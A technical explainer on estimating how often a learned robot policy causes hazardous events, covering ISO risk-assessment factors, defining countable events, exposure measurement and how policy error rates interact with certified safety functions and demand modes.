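# Estimating how often a learned robot policy will behave hazardously

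## Why a learned policy has no failure rate to look up

A learned robot policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings and instructions to robot motion, and its behaviour comes from training data instead of rules an engineer wrote. Such policies run on industrial arms, mobile robots and humanoids, some of which work around people. Anyone who builds a machine for a workplace has to assess its risks, including how likely it is to do something that can hurt somebody. For a switch or a valve, an engineer can often start from the manufacturer's reliability figures. A learned policy comes with no such figure, and a better data sheet would not solve the problem, because the usual definition of a failure rate has to be modified before it applies to a policy.

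### What the number is for

Machine builders take their method from ISO 12100, the general machinery standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2010 edition, *Safety of machinery*, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Risk combines how probable harm is with how severe it would be.

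ISO's practical guide to the method, ISO/TR 14121-2 (reissued in full by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Safety of Machinery*, 2024), divides the probability of harm into exposure, the probability that a hazardous event occurs, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose an arm packs parcels beside a walkway, and the hazardous event is the arm swinging out over the walkway. Exposure is how often, and for how long, someone is walking there. Avoidance is whether that person can step back in time, which depends on the arm's speed and how much warning its motion gives. The probability of occurrence is the probability that the arm swings out, whether or not anyone is in the way.

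It is important to keep the three factors separate. A new floor plan changes exposure and a lower speed limit makes avoidance easier, but neither makes the policy less likely to send the arm the wrong way. In one of the guide's worked methods, assessors estimate the three factors independently, using the worst credible assumption for each. An assessor who lowers the probability of the swing because the walkway is usually empty, and then lowers exposure for the same reason, has counted the empty walkway twice.

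Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) lists the factors that ISO 12100 names for estimating the middle value: statistics such as reliability figures, the history of accidents and damage to health, and a comparison with the known risks of similar machinery in similar use. These suit a press or a conveyor, because thousands of nearly identical machines have been in use for decades, but they suit a new policy badly. Reliability data describe components rather than a policy's behavior. An accident history takes years to build up, and by then the developer may have replaced the policy several times. Comparison assumes that machines that look alike behave alike, and two outwardly identical arms with different training may not.

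Assessors usually lack precise probabilities of harm for ordinary machines too. The Bureau of Indian Standards concedes in its guide that empirical data on the probability of harm are rare and that choosing a probability without them is subjective, so it recommends brainstorming with knowledgeable people. The guide's scoring classes for occurrence mostly describe whether a kind of component will fail or a person will make a mistake. Heinrich Mödden, writing on probability and yearly accident data, describes numerical probabilities as new to general machinery safety, where proven practice rests on qualitative requirements, and reports that they sometimes unsettle experienced designers. A defensible rate for a learned policy is therefore more than assessors usually supply for a conveyor, and they lack the long experience that informs their guesses about conveyors.

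### How a contactor gets its rate

A contactor is an electrically operated switch that connects a motor to its power supply. If its contacts weld together, the motor stays powered when it should be off. Contactors wear with use, so manufacturers give their lifetime in switching cycles.

The figures that follow are an illustration. A manufacturer switches a large batch of identical contactors on a test bench under their rated load, and after 1,000,000 cycles a tenth of them have failed dangerously. Engineers write this cycle life as B10D. A robot cell then uses the same model and switches it 20 times an hour, so the contactor reaches its million cycles after T = 50,000 hours. If the failure rate λ is constant, the share of units that have failed by time t is

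1 − e^(−λt)

Setting this to 0.1 at t = T gives

λ = −ln(0.9) / T ≈ 0.105 / 50,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour,

or one in roughly 475,000 hours.

With a constant failure rate, a unit that has survived five years is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. This describes many electronic parts reasonably well, but it is doubtful for anything that wears. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guidance *Safety of machinery* (2023) notes that most calculations in the standards use the exponential distribution, which assumes a constant rate and typically applies to electronics. For mechanical and other technologies, it uses the Weibull distribution, in which the rate can rise or fall with age, and allows the exponential only under restrictions.

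A constant rate still works for a contactor that is replaced on schedule, because the average rate over the first T hours is 0.105/T for any ageing curve on which a tenth of the units fail by T. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the true curve is a Weibull with shape parameter 2. The rate then starts at zero and rises linearly to 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 50,000 hours, twice the average. If maintenance staff replace the contactor at that point, the constant rate is a fair summary of its working life. If they leave it in place for 100,000 hours, the rate reaches 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, four times the constant rate used in the calculation.

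The bench figure also applies in the factory, because contacts erode by the same physical process in both places. For a comparable load, the assessor needs to know only how many switching operations the site performs per hour. A cell that switches 40 times an hour has twice the failure rate of one that switches 20 times.

### Why the same method fails for software

Wear is the standard example of what engineers call a random failure. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, gives the definition from ISO/TR 12489, a reliability guide for the oil and gas industry. Nobody can predict with certainty whether a particular random failure will occur, but its rate may be predictable, which makes calculation possible. A systematic failure, by contrast, occurs with probability 1 whenever certain conditions are met. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) traces such faults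 to specification and design errors, which stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition or a wrong sensor reading exposes them.

Hardware can fail systematically too, so the distinction is less clear in practice. ISO's oil and gas guide, *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries* (2013), excludes non-random failures from its scope but acknowledges that field reliability data partly include them. A failure rate calculated from field records may therefore reflect some design errors as well as wear.

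Software has no wear to measure. IEC defines failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and a note to the definition, which goes back to ISO 12100, adds that the concept "does not apply to items consisting of software only". This is because a program that mishandles an input on Friday would have mishandled it on Monday, so it has not lost an ability it once had.

A robot can fail when a part such as a motor or camera breaks, and the hardware methods then apply to that part. But failure is defined as the end of an ability. If a policy never had the ability to handle glossy parcels, the robot lost no ability when its arm swung at one, and no component's failure rate covers the swing.

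### Hazardous with nothing broken

ISO describes machine learning in machinery as two stages, training and inference. In training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often many millions of them, until its outputs resemble human demonstrations or earn a high score in practice runs. In inference, the network computes motions from live sensor readings, normally with its parameters fixed. The parameters contain no line that an inspector could read as "stay clear of the walkway". How strongly the network tends to avoid the walkway depends on its training data.

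Go back to the arm beside the walkway, and suppose its developers trained the policy on matt cardboard boxes. A customer ships parcels in glossy wrap. Late on a winter afternoon, sunlight glares off one of them, the network computes a motion towards an edge that is not there, and the arm swings out. The camera is within specification, the motors follow their commands exactly, and the software is identical, byte for byte, to the version that passed its tests. A technician who went looking for the fault would find none. (Some policies also draw random numbers when they generate a motion, so the same scene can end well once and badly the next time. That randomness has nothing to do with wear either.)

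ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5, 2021) uses a driverless factory vehicle as its example of a machine whose risks change through learning. The conventional vehicle follows fixed routes, mostly separate from its surroundings. The vehicle with machine learning calculates its own routes and speeds to optimise transport through the plant, and it may cross areas where people turn up at random. A table comparing the two lists extra sources of collision risk for the learning vehicle: higher speed, higher acceleration, sudden changes of direction, and movement through areas without enough clearance. All of these can arise in a vehicle with no faults, and they all depend on the plant, because the software optimises against the distances and obstacles there.

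### The sense in which a rate still exists

If a policy's errors are systematic, it may look like a mistake to give them a rate at all. The way out is to put the randomness in the surroundings. The policy's response to a given scene may be fixed, but nobody knows in advance when that scene will arise, and over many hours of work it arises with some frequency. For scenes of type i, let fᵢ be the number per hour at a site and pᵢ the probability that the policy turns such a scene into a hazardous event. Then

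hazardous-event rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

The pᵢ depend mainly on the policy and the fᵢ on the site. Suppose that one in every thousand glossy parcels handled under glare causes the policy to send the arm over the walkway. A warehouse with west-facing windows handles two such parcels an hour, so it has 0.002 hazardous events per hour, or one every 500 hours. Another warehouse handles one in a 40-hour week, so it has 0.000025 per hour, or one every 40,000 hours. The rates differ by a factor of 80, although the robot and the policy are the same.

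For the contactor, the calculation depended on the site only through one number that anyone could count. A learned policy's rate depends on a list of scene types that nobody can complete and whose probabilities nobody has measured, and the list may omit the worst ones. The rate is therefore meaningful only when stated with the operating conditions it is claimed for: the tasks, objects, layout, lighting, people and policy version. Retraining the network changes the pᵢ. The rate may also vary from hour to hour. Failures caused by glare, for example, would cluster on sunny afternoons, so a yearly average would understate the danger at four o'clock in December.

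Mödden argues that probability makes sense in machinery safety if one reads the yearly accident figures as the result of a huge random experiment on a population of comparable machines. Each accident has its own causes, many of them not random, but the totals can still follow statistical patterns. The argument depends on the machines being comparable, which is the hardest thing to establish for robots that run learned policies.

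### What the standards offer an assessor

The 2021 technical report is ISO's most direct treatment of the subject, and it is short. In two of its examples, learning has no effect on safety. One is a crop sprayer that recognises weeds and doses them individually, while the cab protects the operator from the spray as before. The other is a laser-cutting machine that tries different ways of lifting cut parts off the sheet and passes the successful ones on to other machines of its type. Its behaviour changes continually, but guards restrict access to the cutting table, so ISO finds no additional hazard. Fencing off a robot likewise removes much of the problem. Learning does have safety implications in the report's driverless vehicle example, because the vehicle is not fenced off.

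The report prescribes the ordinary method for that vehicle. It concludes that ISO 12100 can "completely" address the risks of machine learning, provided the manufacturer specifies the intended use and limits and deals with the risks within them. The conclusion depends almost entirely on that condition. The report does not cover systems "designed to act beyond specified limits" with unpredictable effects, or safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors.

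The scope of the exclusion is debatable. A manufacturer can specify a humanoid's speed and the area it may enter, but it is harder to specify what the humanoid will do when its policy accepts any spoken instruction from a worker. The most likely way to stay within the report's terms is to follow its vehicle example, in which route and speed vary only within predetermined boundaries and the machine slows or stops when its sensors detect people. Even then, the table describes the interaction between people and machine inside the boundary as undetermined. It lists factors that could make a collision more likely but gives no way to estimate how often they occur.

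Robot standards do not supply a failure rate for a learned policy. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for manufacturers of industrial robots. The older edition devoted six paragraphs to risk assessment and listed points that every assessment had to cover, including unexpected start-up and access by personnel. The 2025 edition replaces them with a single requirement to assess the robot's risks in accordance with ISO 12100:2010. Some of the old detail moved into the design chapters, but the assessment method did not, so the manufacturer of an arm that runs a learned policy has the same general guidance on estimating how likely a hazardous event is as the manufacturer of a packaging machine. The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot"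 with "collaborative application", which Hartmann and colleagues read as reflecting the view that safety depends on the whole application and not on the robot alone. That view is consistent with a failure rate that depends on both the policy and the site.

ISO is revising ISO 12100, but slowly. The first draft of the new edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), brings machine learning into the scope and adds the "evolving behaviour" of AI to what an assessor must consider when identifying hazards. Its list of main changes includes nothing new on estimating the probability of a hazardous event. In December 2025 the testing company Intertek (2025) thought a final draft was possible in 2026, but had strong reservations. The revision was still at the enquiry stage the following July, when a third draft went out for a 12-week ballot on 20 July 2026, according to Certifico's *Informazione tecnica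 HSE* (2026). Since ISO 10218-1:2025 cites the 2010 edition by date, a new ISO 12100 would not by itself change what the robot standard requires.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, as Intertek notes. The committees have been trying to bring the revised standard into line with it, but the regulation will apply even if the revision is not finished by then.

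The United States is still gathering information on this question. On 23 November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal institute for workplace safety research, published eight questions about humanoid robots at work. One is what tests or measures would show how safe the robots are under realistic working conditions, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). NIOSH observes that humanoids may run updatable or adaptable software, and that experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer the questions this raises. The notice proposes no rules, and NIOSH is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

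## Defining the hazardous event and the conditions it is counted in

A hazardous-event rate is a count of events divided by an amount of operation, and people can disagree about both. Suppose two engineers watch the same recording of the parcel arm beside the walkway and note each time "the policy misbehaves". If one counts every jerky motion and the other counts only the swings that end above the walkway, their rates may differ by a factor of ten.

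### An event two observers would count alike

A definition is good enough when a recording can settle whether the event happened. It has to specify which part of the robot matters, what to measure, where the limit lies, and when one event ends and the next begins. For the parcel arm, an assessor might write, as an illustration:

> Any part of the arm, the gripper or a held parcel crosses the vertical plane above the walkway's painted edge while the motors have power. The event ends once everything has stayed behind the plane for ten seconds.

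An arm that hesitates at the edge may cross it five times in two seconds. Without the second sentence of the definition, observers would have to decide whether to count that as one event or five. The definition leaves out whether anyone is on the walkway because that is part of exposure.

The same approach works for other hazards. The limits in this table are illustrations.

| Loose description | Countable event | A decision the assessor must make |
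|---|---|---|
| The arm moves too fast near someone | Any point on the arm exceeds 250 mm/s while a person is within 1 m of it | Which sensor supplies the distance |
| The arm pushes too hard near someone | Force at the gripper exceeds 100 N while a person is within 1 m of it | Whether pressing a part into its fixture counts |
| The robot drops its load | An object over 0.2 kg leaves the gripper more than 0.3 m above the surface below, without a release command | Whether a drop inside a closed bin counts |
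| The humanoid falls | Any part except the feet touches the floor, without a command to kneel or reach down | Whether a fall that a test tether catches counts |

A test robot that hangs from a tether never reaches the floor, so under this wording its fall rate is zero however often it loses its balance. The speed and force events already require a person to be close, so their rates include exposure, and multiplying by exposure again would count it twice.

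A speed limit can also vary with distance. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe two working robot cells in which the arm stops when a person comes within a distance d₀ and may run at full speed when the person is at least d₁ away. In between, the permitted share of full speed is

(d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

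where d is the distance between person and robot. If d₀ is 1.4 m and d₁ is 2.4 m (again an illustration), a person 1.9 m away limits the arm to half speed. A hazardous event is then any stretch in which the arm moves faster than the formula allows.

Assessors should test a definition before collecting evidence with it. Two people can separately score the same few hours of recordings, and wherever their counts differ, the wording probably needs work. After that, the wording should stay fixed, because an assessor who can redefine the event after seeing unfavorable results can arrive at almost any rate.

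### Why 96% success is not a safety figure

Developers usually report how often a policy completes its task. On 10 November 2026, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Such a model is a learned policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot motion. Google DeepMind tried it with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 humanoids sorted loose metal brackets into containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that they succeeded 96% of the time and describes the project as a proof of concept.

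An assessor can do little with this number. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the duration of the task or the pace of the line. Without the pace, nobody can convert a 4% failure share into failures per hour. The failure share per bracket also depends on what counts as one success. If a success is one bracket in the right container, 4% of brackets went wrong. If it is a complete kit of, say, ten brackets, and errors are independent across brackets, only about 0.4% of brackets went wrong.

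Those gaps are fixable. The harder problem is that task failure and danger are different things. A robot that closes its hand on empty air has failed without harming anyone, but one that flings a bracket across the aisle has failed in a way that could injure someone. A robot can also get a perfect score for placing every bracket correctly even if its elbow sweeps through the spot where a worker usually stands.

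*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) shows how much the mix of failures can vary. Kim, whose company develops the testing tool, simulated tens of thousands of pick-and-place runs and classified each as a success, missed grasp, dropped object, collision or time-out. The controller was scripted, not learned, but the categories suit either kind. A Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper failed in 10,283 of 20,000 runs. Time-outs made up 38.1% of the failures and missed grasps 14.9%, and both are mostly a nuisance. Drops made up 26.6% and collisions 20.4%, or roughly 2,100 runs. A UR5e arm with a suction gripper failed in 2,568 of 10,000 runs, and every failure was a missed grasp. Kim varied fewer conditions for the UR5e, so this is not a fair comparison of the arms. Even so, a reader could not tell from the success rates alone, 48.6% and 74.3%, that the Franka had about 2,100 collisions and the UR5e had none.

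Kim counts a run as a success if the object comes to rest within 3 cm of its target, and as a collision if the arm touches any other object. The simulation varied obstacles, friction and weight but did not include people, so a run in which the arm swung fast through a space where someone might stand would still count as a success. Kim does set a separate limit for each measure. To be fit for use, a controller must succeed in at least 92% of runs, have no collisions, and drop the object in no more than 3% of runs. At 120 picks an hour, the drop limit would permit 3.6 drops an hour, which may be acceptable for foam blocks but would be hard to accept for steel castings.

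Google DeepMind also published a percentage that does concern safety. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of attacks in a new test of hundreds of prompts disguised as normal requests, 凤凰网 reports. But Argon is not the model that moved the brackets, and its resistance to malicious instructions can't be used to estimate how often an arm will swing too wide on an ordinary shift, when the instructions are honest.

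### From failed picks to contacts

To get from a rate of task failures to a rate of contact with people, an assessor has to estimate the steps between them. In an example with illustrative numbers, a robot makes 120 picks an hour and 4% of them fail. The robot makes a hazardous motion in 1% of the failures. A person is within reach 5% of the time, and half of the people within reach when such a motion occurs cannot avoid contact.

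120 × 0.04 = 4.8 failed picks per hour

4.8 × 0.01 = 0.048 hazardous motions per hour

0.048 × 0.05 = 0.0024 hazardous motions per hour with a person in reach

0.0024 × 0.5 = 0.0012 contacts per hour

That is 1.2 × 10⁻³ contacts per hour, or about 2.4 in a 2,000-hour year. The hazardous-event rate is the 0.048 per hour on the second line, or about one event every 21 hours. The 5% is the exposure, and the half is the chance of failing to avoid harm. The calculation does not include severity.

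The number of contacts a year depends heavily on what share of failures are hazardous. With the same 96% success rate, the robot makes 0.24 contacts a year if that share is 0.1% and 24 if it is 10%. A few hundred trials could be enough to estimate the 4% failure rate, but the 1% hazardous share requires someone to review the failures one by one, and hazardous motions may be too rare to appear in a few hundred trials at all.

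The chain also starts from failures, so it leaves out hazardous motions in picks that succeed. If one successful pick in 1,000 includes such a motion, the 115.2 successful picks an hour would add about 0.115 hazardous motions an hour, more than twice as many as the failures produce. The yearly total would rise from 2.4 contacts to about 8. It is therefore safer to look for the hazardous event in every run and use the task result only to help explain it.

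### Per hour, per pick, or per hour with someone there

Now suppose the assessor has a month's log for a similar robot. The robot worked for 200 hours and made 24,000 picks, and a person was within its reach for 10 of those hours. The log contains 10 hazardous motions, 4 of which happened while a person was within reach.

The rate per pick is one in 2,400. Developers like this unit because their trials consist of picks, but it doesn't show how fast the robot works. If the owner doubles the pace and the policy performs equally well on each pick, the rate per pick stays the same but people face twice as many hazardous motions an hour. A rate per pick may also leave out motions between picks, such as when the arm restarts after a jam.

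The rate is 0.05 events per hour of operation. This is a better main figure, partly because reliability figures for safety equipment are also given per hour, but it depends on which hours are counted. If the log had included another 200 hours in which the arm was powered but idle, the rate would have halved with no improvement in the policy. An hour of operation should therefore mean an hour in which the policy controls the robot and has work to do. Even then, a reader cannot tell from the rate whether the events happened at night in an empty hall or at shift change.

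The rate per hour with a person in reach is 0.4 (4 events in 10 hours). This is eight times the overall rate, and it describes the hours in which someone could get hurt. But it doesn't show how many such hours there are. A robot with a rate of 0.4 and one visitor a year is a smaller problem than a robot with a rate of 0.05 and a permanent co-worker. Evidence in this unit also accumulates slowly, and a rate based on four events has wide confidence bounds. It is sensible to report the hourly rate along with the pace and the hours with a person in reach, so that others can convert it.

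### When presence changes the policy

An assessor who had only the overall rate from the same log would underestimate the number of contacts. Multiplying 0.05 hazardous motions an hour by 5% exposure and by the one-half chance of contact gives 0.00125 contacts an hour, or 2.5 a year. But the log contains 4 hazardous motions with a person in reach in 200 hours, or 0.02 an hour. Half of those lead to contact, so the expected number is 0.01 contacts an hour, or 20 a year.

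The multiplication assumed that the policy errs equally often whether or not anyone is there. The correct formula is

contacts per hour = share of time with a person in reach × hazardous motions per hour during that time × probability of not avoiding contact

and the overall rate can replace the middle term only if presence makes no difference. Testing in an empty cell makes the error larger. The robot in the log made 6 hazardous motions in its 190 hours alone, or 0.032 an hour, from which the assessor would have predicted 1.6 contacts a year instead of 20.

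Such an effect is plausible, though its size here is invented. A worker's sleeve may block the camera's view of a parcel, or the training data may contain few scenes with people. A failure can also bring a person into reach, as when the arm drops a parcel and a worker walks over to pick it up just as the policy tries to recover. The chance of avoidance may change too, since someone bent over a bin is less likely to step back than someone walking past.

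A person's presence can also make a policy safer. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that detect when people enter their operating area and are meant to stop work, but the company warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". If it works most of the time, the simple product overstates the danger. Finding out which effect is larger requires counting hazardous events separately with people, or realistic stand-ins, in reach.

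### Measuring how often someone is in reach

Exposure is probably the easiest factor in the chain to measure, but assessors often guess it. Bajrami and colleagues, at Fraunhofer IPA in Stuttgart, mounted a depth camera in each of two working cells at two companies and recorded people's positions over several shifts. Their software estimates each person's pose, projects it onto the floor plan and adds up the positions into a heatmap. It also labels each person as working at the cell or passing through.

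In both cells, people spent most of their time in a compact area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone. The surrounding traffic differed noticeably between the cells, although they were similar in size and equipment. An assessor therefore has weak grounds for borrowing an exposure figure from a similar-looking cell.

To raise productivity, the team replayed the recorded movements against alternative protective fields, the areas in which a person's presence stops the robot, and counted the stops each field would have caused. In one cell they proposed to shorten the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and output rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. A heatmap shows which parts of the cell people occupy more often than others, but not the share of the shift in which somebody is within the arm's reach. The system also records how many people are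 present at each moment and where they go, so an assessor could easily compute that share by dividing the time with anyone in reach by the total operating time. If the camera and the robot share a clock, the assessor can also see which hazardous events happened with a person in reach, and no longer has to assume that the events are independent of people's presence.

The method may underestimate exposure because a person hidden behind a pallet does not appear in the data. There is also no occupancy data for a cell that has not been built, and a new robot may attract onlookers that the old one did not. Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers beyond the two companies, partly because of concerns about data protection.

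### A worked model from agriculture

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability that a robot treating strawberry plants with ultraviolet light will injure someone. The light controls mildew but harms human eyes. The risk is highest when the robot moves from one row to the next and somebody approaches from the side.

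The model counts a person as injured as soon as they are within 3 m of the robot during a row change. Two observers who measured the distance would agree on the count, but the definition merges the hazardous event with the harm, so someone who stands 2.9 m away for a second counts as injured. This errs on the side of caution, and the output is therefore not really a probability of injury.

The model represents the person, the robot and its detection system separately and advances all three in time steps. At each step, the person may come closer and the detector may notice them, in which case the robot pauses. A person who knows the risk enters the outer, middle and inner zones with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so the chance of walking straight to the inner zone is 0.075. For someone determined to reach the robot, all three probabilities are 1. An average detector notices a person with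 probability 0.4 in the outer zone, which is more than 7 m away, and 0.7 in the middle zone. A high-performance detector does so with probability 0.99 in both.

Adam and colleagues found injury probabilities above 0.1 with no working detector and above 0.01 with an average one. They report that a high-performance detector reduces the probability a hundredfold compared with having none. Their model improves on the simple chain because the robot's behaviour depends on where the person is. However, they assumed the values for human awareness and detector accuracy rather than measuring them, so the results are more useful for comparing designs than as absolute figures.

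The probabilities are also per encounter at a given time step, not per hour of work. To get an hourly figure, the farm would need to know how often people turn up. If the probability were 0.01 per encounter, for example, one encounter every 10 hours would give a rate of 0.001 per hour, and one every 1,000 hours would give 0.00001. The farm could estimate how often people turn up from a camera record like the one Bajrami and colleagues collected.

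### What to write down with the rate

Whoever states a rate should attach a description of the operating conditions that is detailed enough for somebody else to recognise when they no longer hold:

- **Task:** what the robot does and at what pace, including start-up and recovery after a jam.
- **Objects:** sizes, weights and surfaces, and roughly how common each kind is.
- **Layout:** the positions of the robot, cameras, bins, walkways, windows and lamps.
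- **People:** how many come within reach, for how long, what they are doing there, and whether they have had training.
- **Policy version:** the exact network parameters, together with the speed limits, camera settings and standing instructions in use.

The description of the conditions needs to include how common the objects are, as well as their range. In Kim's simulations, the Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of runs when Kim spread the test conditions evenly over the whole range, and in 63.9% when Kim concentrated them where earlier runs had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. Both campaigns used the same arm and controller, and every condition in the second lay within the range of the first.

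## What the policy demands of certified safety functions

A robot that makes 0.048 hazardous motions an hour, as in the illustration above, makes one about every 21 hours. Nobody should put it beside a walkway unless something else can stop it. Most installations have such a safeguard. The policy commands the motion, and separate, certified safety functions limit the robot's speed, its force or its distance from people. How much the policy's hazard rate matters then depends on how often the policy triggers those functions and whether they can detect what has gone wrong.

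### The usual arrangement

For the parcel arm, a laser scanner might monitor the walkway. When a person comes too close, a safety controller running a short, fixed program triggers a stop, and the drives brake the arm or lose power. The policy cannot override the stop. IEC's 2023 machinery guidance divides such a function into three parts: detection, evaluation and the action that makes the machine safe.

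ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 grade safety functions by their PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. PL d and SIL 2 each require a PFH from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶, so a function at the lower end of that range fails dangerously once in ten million hours on average.

IEC's guidance calls for safety functions to be separate from and independent of the ordinary machine control system, which on a learned robot includes the policy. Assessors give the ordinary control system no credit for reducing risk and do not consider its reliability when they evaluate the safety function. They can therefore rate the scanner and its stop without knowing anything about the neural network. This works only if the safety function can handle everything the network might do.

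### What counts as a demand

A demand is an event that causes the safety function to act. Suppose the scanner beside the parcel arm stops it six times an hour. In most of these stops, the arm is moving correctly and someone has walked close by. In an average of 0.5 stops an hour, the arm is on course to hit the person.

Either figure could pass for the demand rate. A note in IEC's guidance says that, for deciding which mode of operation applies, the demand rate can mean the rate of events in which harm would occur if the safety function did not intervene. The note adds that this may be lower than the rate at which the function is actually triggered. By that reading the parcel cell has 0.5 demands an hour. The 0.0012 contacts an hour in the earlier illustration are also a demand rate in this sense, because that calculation included no safety function. The narrower rate is the right one for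 estimating accidents, but all six stops count when the question is wear. (The stops are also evidence about the policy, if somebody sorts the dangerous ones from the rest.)

IEC defines three modes:

- **Low demand:** no more than one demand a year.
- **High demand:** more than one demand a year.
- **Continuous:** the function keeps the machine safe as part of normal operation, so its failure can lead directly to a hazard.

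In low demand mode, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function is out of order when it is needed. In the other two modes, it is the PFH. The main body of IEC 62061 covers only high demand and continuous mode, and IEC's guidance likewise leaves low demand to the process industry. According to the guidance, machines vary so much that the demand rate on functions that protect people is unknown, somewhere between once an hour and once a year, so designers assume high demand. The parcel arm, at six stops an hour, is well inside high demand and above that range.

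### Rare and frequent demands

The policy's error rate affects the number of accidents in one of these regimes and hardly at all in the other. To see why, let D be the hourly rate of harmful demands, λ the rate at which the safety function fails dangerously (its PFH), and τ the number of hours between tests at which such a failure would be found and repaired. For now, assume the function can sense every demand.

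If the function fails at some point between two tests, it stays failed until the next test, for τ/2 hours on average. The share of time it spends out of order is therefore about

PFD = λτ/2

When demands are rare, few test intervals contain even one, so each demand in effect samples the function at a random moment:

accidents per hour ≈ D × PFD = Dλτ/2

Halving the policy's errors halves the accidents.

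When demands are frequent, the function hardly ever gets as far as the next test in a failed state. It fails, and within an hour or two a demand arrives and somebody gets hurt. Assume that the accident reveals the failure and that the owner repairs the function before restarting the robot. Each dangerous failure then causes one accident, so

accidents per hour ≈ λ

which is the PFH. The policy's error rate has dropped out.

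One formula covers both cases. If the function fails x hours before the next test, the probability of at least one demand in the time left is 1 − e^(−Dx). Averaging over all values of x from 0 to τ gives

accidents per hour = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)]

The table applies it to an illustration with λ = 10⁻⁷ per hour and one test in each 2,000-hour working year.

| Harmful demands per hour | Average time between demands | Accidents per hour |
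|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100,000 hours | 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 hours | 0.37 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.05 | 20 hours | 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ |

Reducing the policy's errors from 5 an hour to 0.05 would lower the accident rate by only 1%. Multiplying five demands an hour by the PFD of 10⁻⁴ gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents an hour, which is 5,000 times too high. The product counts the same broken scanner again at every demand until the yearly test, as if nobody would investigate after the first accident.

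The policy can still affect the PFH itself, through wear. IEC's guidance gives the example of a single contactor with a dangerous-failure life (B10D) of 1,300,000 cycles. Its PFH is 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ at one cycle a day and 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ at one cycle an hour. If each of the parcel arm's six stops an hour opened such a contactor, its PFH would be about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, nearly half of what PL d allows for the entire function. Adding a second, monitored contactor would lower the PFH a great deal, but a designer who expected one stop a day should still redo the calculation.

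### How often to test

When demands are frequent, a yearly test adds almost no protection to a single-channel function, because the next demand comes before the test can reveal a failure. Testing helps only if it happens much more often than demands do.

ISO 13849-1 makes this a rule for Category 2, an architecture in which one channel performs the safety function and separate equipment tests it. Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues (2020), in *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4*, a guide from the German statutory accident insurers' research institute, explain that the standard's simplified PFH calculation requires an average of more than 100 tests per demand. By the formula above, at 100 tests per demand, about 0.5% of the failures that a test can find will be followed by a demand before the test finds them. The standard also accepts as few as 25 tests per demand if the designer adds 10% to the PFH. In one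 of Hauke and colleagues' examples, this raises the PFH from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the function stays in PL d. Alternatively, the demand itself can trigger the test, provided that the machine detects the fault and reaches a safe state before the hazard can arise.

At 0.5 demands an hour, 100 tests per demand means a test at least every 72 seconds, and 25 means one about every five minutes. A cautious designer who counts all six stops an hour as demands needs a test every six seconds to reach 100 per demand. Electronics can often test themselves that quickly while the robot works, but testing a contactor requires opening it, which interrupts the robot. A policy update that triples the number of stops could therefore invalidate the PFH of a Category 2 function even if the function itself hasn't changed. Hauke and colleagues describe the standard's third edition, and ISO published a fourth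 in April 2023, so designers should check the rule against the current text.

In a safety function with two channels, one channel can fail without any visible effect because the other still stops the robot. In non-electronic parts, monitoring may detect the fault only when the part changes state. Frequent demands help because each stop exercises both channels. If the policy improves so much that stops become rare, a first fault can go undetected until a second occurs. Where a functional test is necessary to detect such faults, IEC's guidance calls for one at least every month for SIL 3 and at least every year for SIL 2.

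### Four conditions for leaving the policy uncertified

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which IEC 62061 builds, addresses ordinary control systems whose failures place demands on safety functions. The designer may leave such a control system outside the safety-related category on four conditions, which IEC (1997) set out in clause 7.5.2.4 of the draft of Part 1:

1. Data support the dangerous failure rate claimed for the control system. The data may come from operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis by a recognised procedure, or an industry database for generic equipment.
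2. The claimed rate is no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
3. The designer has identified all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and taken them into account.
4. The control system is separate from and independent of the safety-related systems.

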